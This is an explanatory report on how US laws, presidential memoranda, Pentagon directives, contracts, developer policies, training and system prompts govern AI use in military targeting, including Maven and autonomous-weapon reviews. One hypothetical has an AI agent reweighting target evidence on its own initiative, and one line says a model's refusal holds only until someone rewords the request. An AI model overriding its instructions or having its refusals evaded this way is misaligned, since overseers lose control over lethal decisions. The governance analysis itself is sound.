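# Who writes, approves and issues operational directives for deployed AI systems: developers, civilian officials and the military

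## How instructions reach a deployed AI system

An operational directive for an AI system is an authoritative instruction on what people may, must or must not use the system for. When a government uses a commercial AI model in war, intelligence or policing, such instructions come from several sources. Legislators pass laws, a president or prime minister sets policy, defence officials write rules, and commanders give orders. The company that trained the model also influences its use through the contract it signs, the rules it sets for customers and the training itself. Finally, the user types a request.

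Most public evidence on how these instructions fit together comes from the United States. American forces relied heavily on AI in the 2026 war with Iran, and in the same months the government fell out with one of its main AI suppliers, Anthropic, over who sets the limits on how AI is used. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, was central to both events.

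### Drafting, approval, issuance, delegation and waiver

The person who signs a directive often did not write it. The Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026), which sets out how the Pentagon makes policy, separates drafting, approval and issuance. The office responsible for the subject, which works under a senior official called a Principal Staff Assistant, drafts the text and circulates it within the Department for comment. Lawyers under the General Counsel also review it. The text needs approval before it can take effect. Principal Staff Assistants approve policies in their own fields and can delegate that power only for administrative changes. An administrative unit called the Directives Division then issues the approved text by publishing it as official policy, and keeps the record. The Secretary can also make policy outside this process, by memorandum.

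Delegation means giving someone lower down the power to approve a class of actions, in advance and within stated limits. For example, a general might let a subordinate approve strikes on missile launchers in open desert but keep the power to approve strikes in towns. A waiver is a recorded decision to set a requirement aside, in a given case or for a given time. The power to grant waivers can be broad. In January 2026 the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), the board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring that are not set by statute.

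### The chain of command and civilian control

Congress set the U.S. military chain of command in section 162 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Unless the President directs otherwise, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations with forces from several services. Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, is a combatant command.

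The country's most senior officer, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is outside this chain of command. He advises the President and may pass the Secretary's orders on to commanders, but he cannot issue his own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command of the U.S. military traces the arrangement to a compromise after the Second World War. President Truman wanted the services to work more closely together, while others feared that a unified military would become powerful enough to threaten civilian control. The compromise made the Joint Chiefs an advisory body. Some confusion over who ran operations lasted until 1986, when Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act after failures that included the attempted hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983.

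A second line runs from the President through the Secretary to the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, who recruit, train and equip forces but do not direct them in combat. The organisation that buys access to an AI system may therefore not be the one that uses it in a war.

Civilian control is the principle that elected and appointed civilians, not officers, decide on the use of military force. Armed forces have the means to coerce everyone else in the state, and voters cannot remove a general, but they can remove a President or elect a Congress that refuses funding. The Constitution also divides power among civilians. The President commands the forces, while Congress declares war, makes rules for the forces and may not fund an army for more than two years at a time. AI suppliers and software have no place in this chain of authority, though both can affect the results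 of its decisions.

### Commercial models inside the Maven Smart System

The best-documented deployment is the Maven Smart System, the platform that American commands use to organise intelligence and plan strikes. Terrill noted in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) that the government owns the system and the software company Palantir develops it. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

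*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of how Maven works. The platform puts drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result, all on one screen. A separate Palantir layer, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, adds large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They answer questions in plain language, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

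The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Pentagon officials quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). One official credited the system with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Palantir deploys language models that other firms train. In an interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made this distinction and described the company's business as deploying those models safely in specific uses. An integrator like Palantir is separate from the developer, and its engineers make choices that neither the developer nor the commander makes.

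Maven ran on Anthropic's Claude for its first years with language models. It stopped using Claude after Anthropic refused a contract clause allowing any lawful use, but accounts conflict on when. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters in September that all Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). People familiar with the work told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven (republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). By mid-October, Sankar said, the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

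Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons explains that the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, do not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. A tool that only proposes targets therefore does not need to pass the senior review required for a missile that selects its own targets.

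After conversations with Palantir representatives, Rozouvan reported in *Special Report* that users can automate parts of the platform to the point where a person approves a target and the software makes the connection from sensor to weapon. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that when an AI agent chooses which evidence to seek and how to interpret it, the human who approves the result has lost most of the judgment that approval is supposed to express. She bases her argument on how such agents work, and concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got in using them this way.

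An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 123 children by the count of Bloomberg, which also reported that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Sankar called that account inaccurate and thought human error likely, but deferred to a final report that had not yet appeared.

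### The layers of instruction

Nine layers of instruction can affect a single use of a model in a system like this. The table shows the usual American pattern, and the speeds are approximate.

| Layer | Who usually writes it | Who approves it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Members of Congress and their staff | Both houses and the President | Usually yearly, in the defence authorisation act |
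| Presidential memorandum | White House staff, with agencies | The President | On signature, though lower layers take months to follow |
| Department directive | The responsible Pentagon office | A senior official, after legal review | Months to years; faster by Secretary's memorandum |
| Rules of engagement and operation order | A commander's planners and lawyers | The commander, or the Secretary or President on reserved matters | Hours to days |
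| Contract term | Contracting officers and company lawyers | Both parties | Days to months |
| Developer's usage policy | The developer's policy staff | The developer's management | At the developer's choice, unless a contract fixes it |
| Training | The developer's researchers | The developer's management | Weeks to months, with each new version |
| System prompt and configuration | The integrator and government application builders | The government office that runs the system | Minutes to days |
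| Operator's request | An analyst or staff officer | Usually nobody in advance | Seconds |

Rules of engagement define when and against whom military forces may use force, and an operation order sets out the plan for a particular mission. A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may and may not do with its model. A system prompt is standing text that the model receives before every request, and configuration covers the other settings, such as which model runs and which data it can access.

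The upper layers take a long time to write and can take even longer to carry out. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and in March 2026 the version in force was three years old. In June, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Secretary 90 days to update it. A decision from the top of the Department can reach a service much faster. The Pentagon wrote to Anthropic on 4 March 2026. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that by 20 March a Marine colonel was telling interviewers his service would not use Claude in Maven. Yet the Department as a whole did not announce until October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that models are hard to remove once engineers have built them into a larger system.

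Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that choosing a vendor now takes days instead of months, and that about 90 percent of the terms in a typical agreement are standard. He added that the formal security approval software needs before it runs on a military network can still take up to 18 months (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

Training deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because a new model can behave differently under the same directive and contract. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the Department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry object that this leaves too little time to find out where a new model fails. Configuration raises a similar problem. Maven includes a tool for building applications on top of language models without writing code, and the people who build them choose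 the model, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Their choice can change the order of a list of targets, and they may be many ranks below anyone who signs directives.

The layers are ranked by legal authority, which does not always match their practical effect. Statutes, memoranda, directives and orders work only when people read and obey them, while training and configuration act on the software directly. A model trained to refuse a task will refuse it even when every official in the chain has authorised the request, at least until someone rewords the request or replaces the model. A presidential ban does not affect an analyst's use of the system until someone turns it into an order or a setting.

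### A worked example: ranking vehicles as possible targets

In a hypothetical case, a combatant command is hunting mobile missile launchers near a town. A computer vision system has marked sixty vehicles. An analyst asks a language model to rank them by how likely each is to be a launcher and to list the ten most worth striking.

Congress will never see this request. It could have forbidden spending on AI target ranking or required the Department to report on it, but only in an earlier year's law and for all such requests. The President could have banned the practice near populated areas or required his own approval for every strike in that country. If he did neither, the request can go ahead. Pentagon officials could have required testing of the ranking function before anyone relied on it, or required a person to check every detection. Directive 3000.09 does not require them to do either,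 because the tool is not a weapon.

The commander has the most discretion to shape the result. In her order, she can name launchers as targets, rule out any vehicle within 500 metres of the hospital, and require two independent sources for each identification. She can delegate approval of strikes on isolated launchers to a subordinate and decide on all other strikes herself.

The company's layers come next. If the contract allows any lawful use, the developer has no contractual ground to object to a lawful ranking. A stricter contract might not give it one either. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a ranked list that a person reviews is neither. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. A developer whose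 usage policy ruled out all targeting would have grounds to object, unless the contract had set that policy aside.

The model may refuse the request because of its training. More likely, it will return a list, and its training will have influenced how it weighed the evidence. Davidovic imagines a drone feed that shows four vehicles, a patrol report of a small convoy, and an intercepted fuel request that fits neither. An agent could, without being told to, treat the mismatch itself as significant and move those vehicles up the list.

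An engineer at the integrator, or an application builder at the command, can change the outcome through the system prompt, for example by requiring the system to give a confidence level and supporting evidence for every vehicle, or to leave out any vehicle that appears in only one feed. An administrator could also switch the function off within minutes. The analyst's wording matters too, because a request for the ten best targets will tend to produce ten even if the evidence supports only four.

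The list then goes to the officer with approval authority, who can still reject it, send it back or order a strike. That officer may be reading a summary that a model helped to write, since one of the BBC's sources said that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for the chain of command. Sankar has said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. By his figures, and assuming an eight-hour working day, staff time per strike has fallen from about four hours to about fourteen seconds.

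## How US directives on military AI are drafted

An action officer, a staff member in the office responsible for a Pentagon directive, writes the draft. That office also reviews everyone else's comments and decides which to accept, so it has the most influence over the wording.

### From first draft to signature

The Department of War's *Processing DoW Issuances* (2025), a guide for action officers, divides the work into five stages. In the first, development, the action officer writes the text on a standard template and gathers comments inside their own part of the Department. The Pentagon sets no time limit for this stage, but when the President, Congress or the Secretary has ordered the text, the Directives Division asks for updates and reports progress to senior leaders.

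In the next stage, precoordination, the Directives Division checks the draft against the Department's standards, and the action officer can ask the General Counsel's lawyers for an early opinion. A senior official then signs a form listing the offices that will comment. Department of War Instruction 5025.01 requires the list to include every component to which the draft assigns duties, along with the Inspector General and the Director of Administration and Management. Combatant commands reply through the Joint Staff, so a headquarters that will use an AI system in war does not send its own formal response. National unions can comment on changes to working conditions, but AI suppliers and Congress have no formal opportunity to comment.

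Formal coordination, the third stage, lasts 30 working days for a new directive. Each office on the list can agree, agree with comments, or object. An office that objects usually has to show that the draft breaks the law or existing policy, creates an unnecessary risk to life or safety, wastes money, or places an unreasonable burden on its resources. If neither the action officer nor, after that, more senior officials can settle the objection, the drafting office can go ahead anyway, but it must explain both sides in the memo that asks for approval. An office that never replies cannot hold up the draft either.

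The fourth stage is a legal sufficiency review, which the drafting office cannot skip or overrule. If the General Counsel's lawyers find the text legally insufficient, the action officer has to rework it and submit it again. The lawyers' comments on policy carry no more weight than anyone else's. A text meant for the public also needs a security review. In the fifth stage, the responsible official approves the directive and the Directives Division publishes it.

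After the development stage, the standard timetable for a new directive is 160 working days, or 192 with the early legal opinion (roughly eight to nine months). In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, or about 62 working days. The Pentagon can meet such a deadline only with an expedited timetable, which its rules permit for presidential priorities.

### Directives, instructions and memos

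People often use "directive" for any order, but the Pentagon distinguishes several kinds of document.

| Document | Who approves it | Standard time after development | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, with an exception for some charters | 160 to 192 working days | Yearly review; update or cancel within 10 years |
| Instruction | A Principal Staff Assistant | Same | Same |
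| Manual | A Principal Staff Assistant, their principal deputy or another Senate-confirmed official | Same | Same |
| Directive-type memorandum | The Secretary, the Deputy or a Principal Staff Assistant; lower officials if it only implements policy | 91 working days | Two years, unless extended |
| Secretary's policy memorandum | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | None set | No set limit |

A directive assigns responsibilities and settles matters that the Secretary wants to oversee directly. It is usually no longer than 12 pages and contains no procedures. An instruction sets policy within one senior official's field and can go into more detail. For example, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved an instruction on software development on 31 August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction makes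 development teams fully accountable for code that AI writes and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It also requires contracts for approved AI services to bar suppliers from sharing government data or using it to train outside models.

Subordinates have to follow a Secretary's policy memorandum, but it is less firmly established than a directive. The issuance rules do not require the Secretary to consult other components or obtain a legal review beforehand, or require anyone to review the memorandum each year. The next Secretary can replace it as quickly as this one issued it. Older directives and instructions also remain in force until someone amends them, so a new memorandum may conflict with them.

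Memoranda are also harder for outsiders to see. The Department posts unclassified ones on a website that only people with a Department access card can open, and releasing one to the public requires separate approval.

### From NSM-25 to the January 2026 strategy

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Its official title, as given in AGORA's archived copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, covers US leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and AI's safety, security and trustworthiness. A companion framework set out the specific limits. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says the framework prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices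 for managing risk.

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarises in its alert *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders and senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

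Hegseth also wrote that the Department must use models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He therefore ordered the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Anthropic refused this clause. The order was one sentence long, and Hegseth left the wording of the clause to the Under Secretary. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

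Contract wording can take much longer than 180 days to reach the people who need it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office issued guidance in December. The Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent out templates for solicitations and contracts on 20 October 2026, about 15 months after the order (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). Each Pentagon component can still adapt the language to its own purchases, so the terms that bind a supplier may come from a contracting office that had no part in the original decision.

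### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, and it has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.
- **Adaptation:** they should draw on commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where commercial products do not fit.
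- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

The assurance pillar's most important clause for developers requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." Because the clause covers what a company is able to do, a promise not to use a remote off switch may not be enough.

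The memorandum's wording is also ambiguous. Read literally, it requires government approval only for modifications and forbids a company from having any power to block or disable a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet*, which summarizes the memorandum, applies prior approval to disabling and degrading as well. A supplier that wanted to suspend a customer for misuse would have no means of doing so under the first reading, but could ask for approval under the second. The memorandum also does not define a material modification, so it is unclear whether a routine update to a model counts.

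To enforce these policies, the Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors, including developers that supply the government only through an integrator such as Palantir. Agencies can terminate for default, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct or provide for an outside body to decide whether one exists.

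Agency heads can waive the termination rule for up to a year when national security requires it. They must personally report each waiver to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn all four pillars into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

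Under the memorandum, commanders, directors and agency heads at every level of command remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting its obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. A commander's responsibility for a mistaken strike has to come from another source, such as military law. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

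NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction, and control is exercised" for a lawful objective. Unlike the statute on the military chain of command, this definition names no offices. It can therefore cover civilian agencies such as the CIA, but it leaves open who designates the individuals.

### Who writes the follow-on texts

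NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents. The table lists the main ones, with deadlines calculated from the date of signature.

| Text | Who must produce it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Secretary | 3 September |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
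| Classified annex on sensitive issues | Nobody named | 3 September |
| Roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | The President's science adviser and the budget director | 3 September |
| Faster procurement processes | The Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence arms | 3 October |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency | 3 October |
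| Standard methods for testing AI systems | The Secretary, through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |
| Training curriculum on AI for national security | The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary | 3 October |
| Revised policies of each agency | The head of the agency | After the new guidance, then yearly review |

Most of these drafters run the organisations that will use the systems. The Secretary has a leading role in five of the first eight texts. The main check comes from White House advisers, who review the risk strategy and testing methods before publication.

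The governance policy comes closest to replacing the NSM-25 framework. Neither the policy nor any part of the annex appears to have become public by early December 2026, although either may exist in restricted form. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on the day he signed, but the new policy was not due for another 90 days. For up to three months, therefore, the old government-wide limits no longer applied, and agencies had only their own policies and the four pillars to follow.

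The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, revised in September, gives some idea of what could fill the gap. It covers the department's intelligence elements and national security systems. It takes its definition of high-impact AI from the budget office memorandum M-25-21, which NSPM-11 suggests as the model for the governance policy. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on particular uses. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and cannot waive the law or government-wide policy.

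Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can do this without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress and without setting an expiry date (FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). NSPM-11 does limit waivers to one year, but only for contracts with companies that agencies would otherwise have to drop.

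Some of the names in these documents are out of date. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the new term covers the same technologies and that agencies do not have to revise older documents. In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, so the tasks that Hegseth gave the CDAO in January now belong to the renamed office. Cameron Stanley still leads it, its programmes continue, and his post has reported to Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, since August 2025 (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). Experts have urged the Pentagon to publish as much about the office as it did when it was the CDAO, as Vincent reported in *Questions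 about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

### Should the executive write its own rules?

One reason to keep drafting within the executive is speed, since AI models change every few months and a President can change policy across the government with one signature. Another is that the Pentagon, the CIA and the Department of Energy now work from the same definitions and take the same position towards suppliers. The White House also argues that authority runs from the American people through their elected President to the person in the field, and that a company that limits how the military uses AI has no such democratic mandate. NSPM-11 also has outside support from Rocco, who in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed its plans to update military AI policies and bring in more technical talent.

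The democratic argument is strongest against companies, because voters cannot remove their chief executives. It is weaker as a reason to leave Congress out, because voters elect Congress too. It also depends on voters being able to see what officials have decided, and much of this policy is in a classified annex, waivers that go only to presidential advisers, and memoranda that the public cannot access. Rules that a president can issue quickly are also easy to reverse. Biden's limits lasted less than two years, and Trump's successor could remove NSPM-11 just as easily.

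EPIC mainly objects that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect civil liberties but gives them little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also criticises a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot change the Constitution, and it separately requires agencies to follow applicable law, so the greater danger is that officials copy the narrower wording into the follow-on rules.

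Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, are more sympathetic in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change. He argues that Biden's policy already included the principle that human commanders must answer for the use of AI, and that this principle has support in both parties. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Horowitz has a good case on accountability, but EPIC and the journal are more accurate on specific limits, because Trump withdrew the framework's prohibitions before the public had seen any replacement.

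Rules on accountability work only if the people who enforce them respect checks on their power. Horowitz doubts that they can be trusted to do so, writing that the White House has spent 18 months showing that it believes executive power has no constraints.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, finds that NSPM-11 does not settle who decides what counts as lawful under an "any lawful use" clause. It could be the developer, the executive's own lawyers, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to write the main parts of the memorandum into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules. That would prevent the next President from revoking them alone. But NSPM-11 also calls for a yearly review of the weapons rules, and Congress would then have to amend the law whenever a review led to a change.

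## Joint civilian and military approval of autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required two civilian officials and a senior military officer to approve certain autonomous weapons before development can begin. Three officials must approve the weapons again before forces can use them. The directive is the clearest American case of civilians and the military sharing approval authority over AI.

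A Deputy Secretary of Defense approved each version of the directive, but other people led the drafting. Scharre, whose *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) annotates the current version, led the working group that drafted the original, which Ashton Carter approved in 2012. Michael Horowitz's office in the Pentagon rewrote it a decade later, and Kathleen Hicks approved the new version in 2023. Horowitz told reporters at the time that the new text was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), but several smaller changes affect who has to approve what.

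### Which weapons need senior review

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous. A weapon that can work either way counts as autonomous.

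Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Autonomous weapons do, unless their intended use falls into one of three groups:

- defending bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- using force that is neither lethal nor kinetic, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment.

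In the first two groups, the weapon may target only objects, not people, and an operator must be able to step in and stop it. One example is the Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Phalanx needs no senior review because it is purely defensive. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

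The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Among defensive weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted only those that protect bases and platforms with people on them. It also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start picking its own targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits this requirement, although a weapon designed to pick its own targets in that situation would now count as autonomous and need review.

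The service that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether it needs review. If the service decides a weapon is exempt, it has to document why. It can ask a working group for advice but does not have to. This judgment is hardest when software changes. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define a substantial difference, so a weapon could change a great deal through a series of updates, none of which looks substantial by itself.

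The first review comes fairly late because formal development in major programmes begins at a decision point called Milestone B, after research and early design. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit research, experiments or prototypes, and that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believe it does. However, the second review applies whenever a weapon enters operational use, even if it is a prototype, because the Department of Defense includes prototypes in its definition of fielding. A service can therefore build and test an autonomous drone without senior review, but it needs approval or a waiver to use the drone in war.

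### What the officials check

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Vice Chairman does not command forces but can block a weapon's fielding by withholding approval. Under the 2012 version, the Chairman signed instead of the Vice Chairman, and a single Under Secretary covered both technology and acquisition.

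All three officials verify the same list of points, which changes between the two stages.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, doctrine and training have shown that they allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate check |
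| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design keeps the chance and consequences of failure low | Protections are in place, and so is a system to monitor changes in use and environment |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
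| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training and an interface they can understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Each of the three officials is responsible for every point, because the directive does not divide subjects such as law and testing among them. In practice they depend on their staffs and on the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which the 2023 revision created. The policy chief picks the group's chair. Other members come from the two other Under Secretaries' offices, the General Counsel, the operational testing office, the AI office and four parts of the Joint Staff. Members must be government employees or serving military personnel, so the company that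 built the weapon has no seat. The group advises but does not vote on approval.

Its members are not fully independent of one another. Emil Michael, as research and engineering chief, gives one of the three approvals required before development, and the AI office also reports to him.

The three senior officials can verify only what the weapon's developers have measured. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not align with the Department's responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, which the senior officials must verify before a weapon is fielded. Some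 of the projects were not weapons and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that any weapon passed senior review without meeting the standard, but it does suggest that the work supporting those reviews is limited. The division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026.

### Objections and waivers

Any of the three officials can stop a weapon, because all of them must approve it. If a system is not approved, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." The directive sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for settling disagreements. But the Secretary outranks all three officials and can change the rule by memorandum. An objection cannot bind the Secretary, though it can force the Secretary to take responsibility for going ahead.

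In October 2026 the Pentagon took a very different approach to weapons that shoot down or jam drones. An official who refuses a request to use such a system must now send written reasons to a joint task force, according to the announcement reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If the official does not act within 30 days, the person who asked notifies the Secretary's office. Many of these systems would probably be exempt from senior review anyway because they defend bases. But the new rules show how procedure can favour approval, since officials must explain a refusal and the announcement mentions no similar duty to explain an approval.

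The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask for a waiver, and the directive does not require the others to agree. For example, if the Vice Chairman objected to a weapon, the acquisition chief could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review. The directive does not define "urgent military need" or set an end date for a waiver.

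Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. There is a good case for having a waiver, because an enemy may introduce a new weapon that forces need to counter within weeks, and a review without a deadline could take much longer. The lack of an end date is harder to defend, because a weapon that the Deputy Secretary exempted in an emergency could stay in use for years without anyone completing the checks in the table.

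The 2023 version of the directive also removed a limit on waivers. Under the 2012 version, the Deputy Secretary could waive everything except the legal review. A separate clause and other Pentagon directives still require the services to carry out legal reviews of their weapons, so a waiver does not make it lawful to buy an unreviewed weapon. But under a waiver, the three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the legal review is complete.

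### How often the Pentagon has used the review

Very little information about senior reviews of autonomous weapons is public. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo" senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need one, or any that met that threshold had received a waiver. The spokesperson's wording is consistent with both explanations.

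According to Vincent (2023), an official said in August 2023 that the review process had started. By October the Pentagon would not say which systems had gone through it, or whether any particular weapon ever would. No count of approvals, refusals or waivers is public. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

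Congress probably knows more than the public does. Laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the Secretary to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. The waiver rule was introduced in the defence authorisation act for 2026, so the notices may not show how often earlier Deputy Secretaries granted waivers.

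Without these numbers, nobody outside government can tell whether the review is demanding. Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet. If he is right, the services would drop poor designs before submitting them, so a high approval rate would not mean the review was weak. But the rate would also be high if officials approved everything they received. Refusals, or conditions attached to approvals, would be better evidence that the review is demanding.

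### What "human judgment" requires

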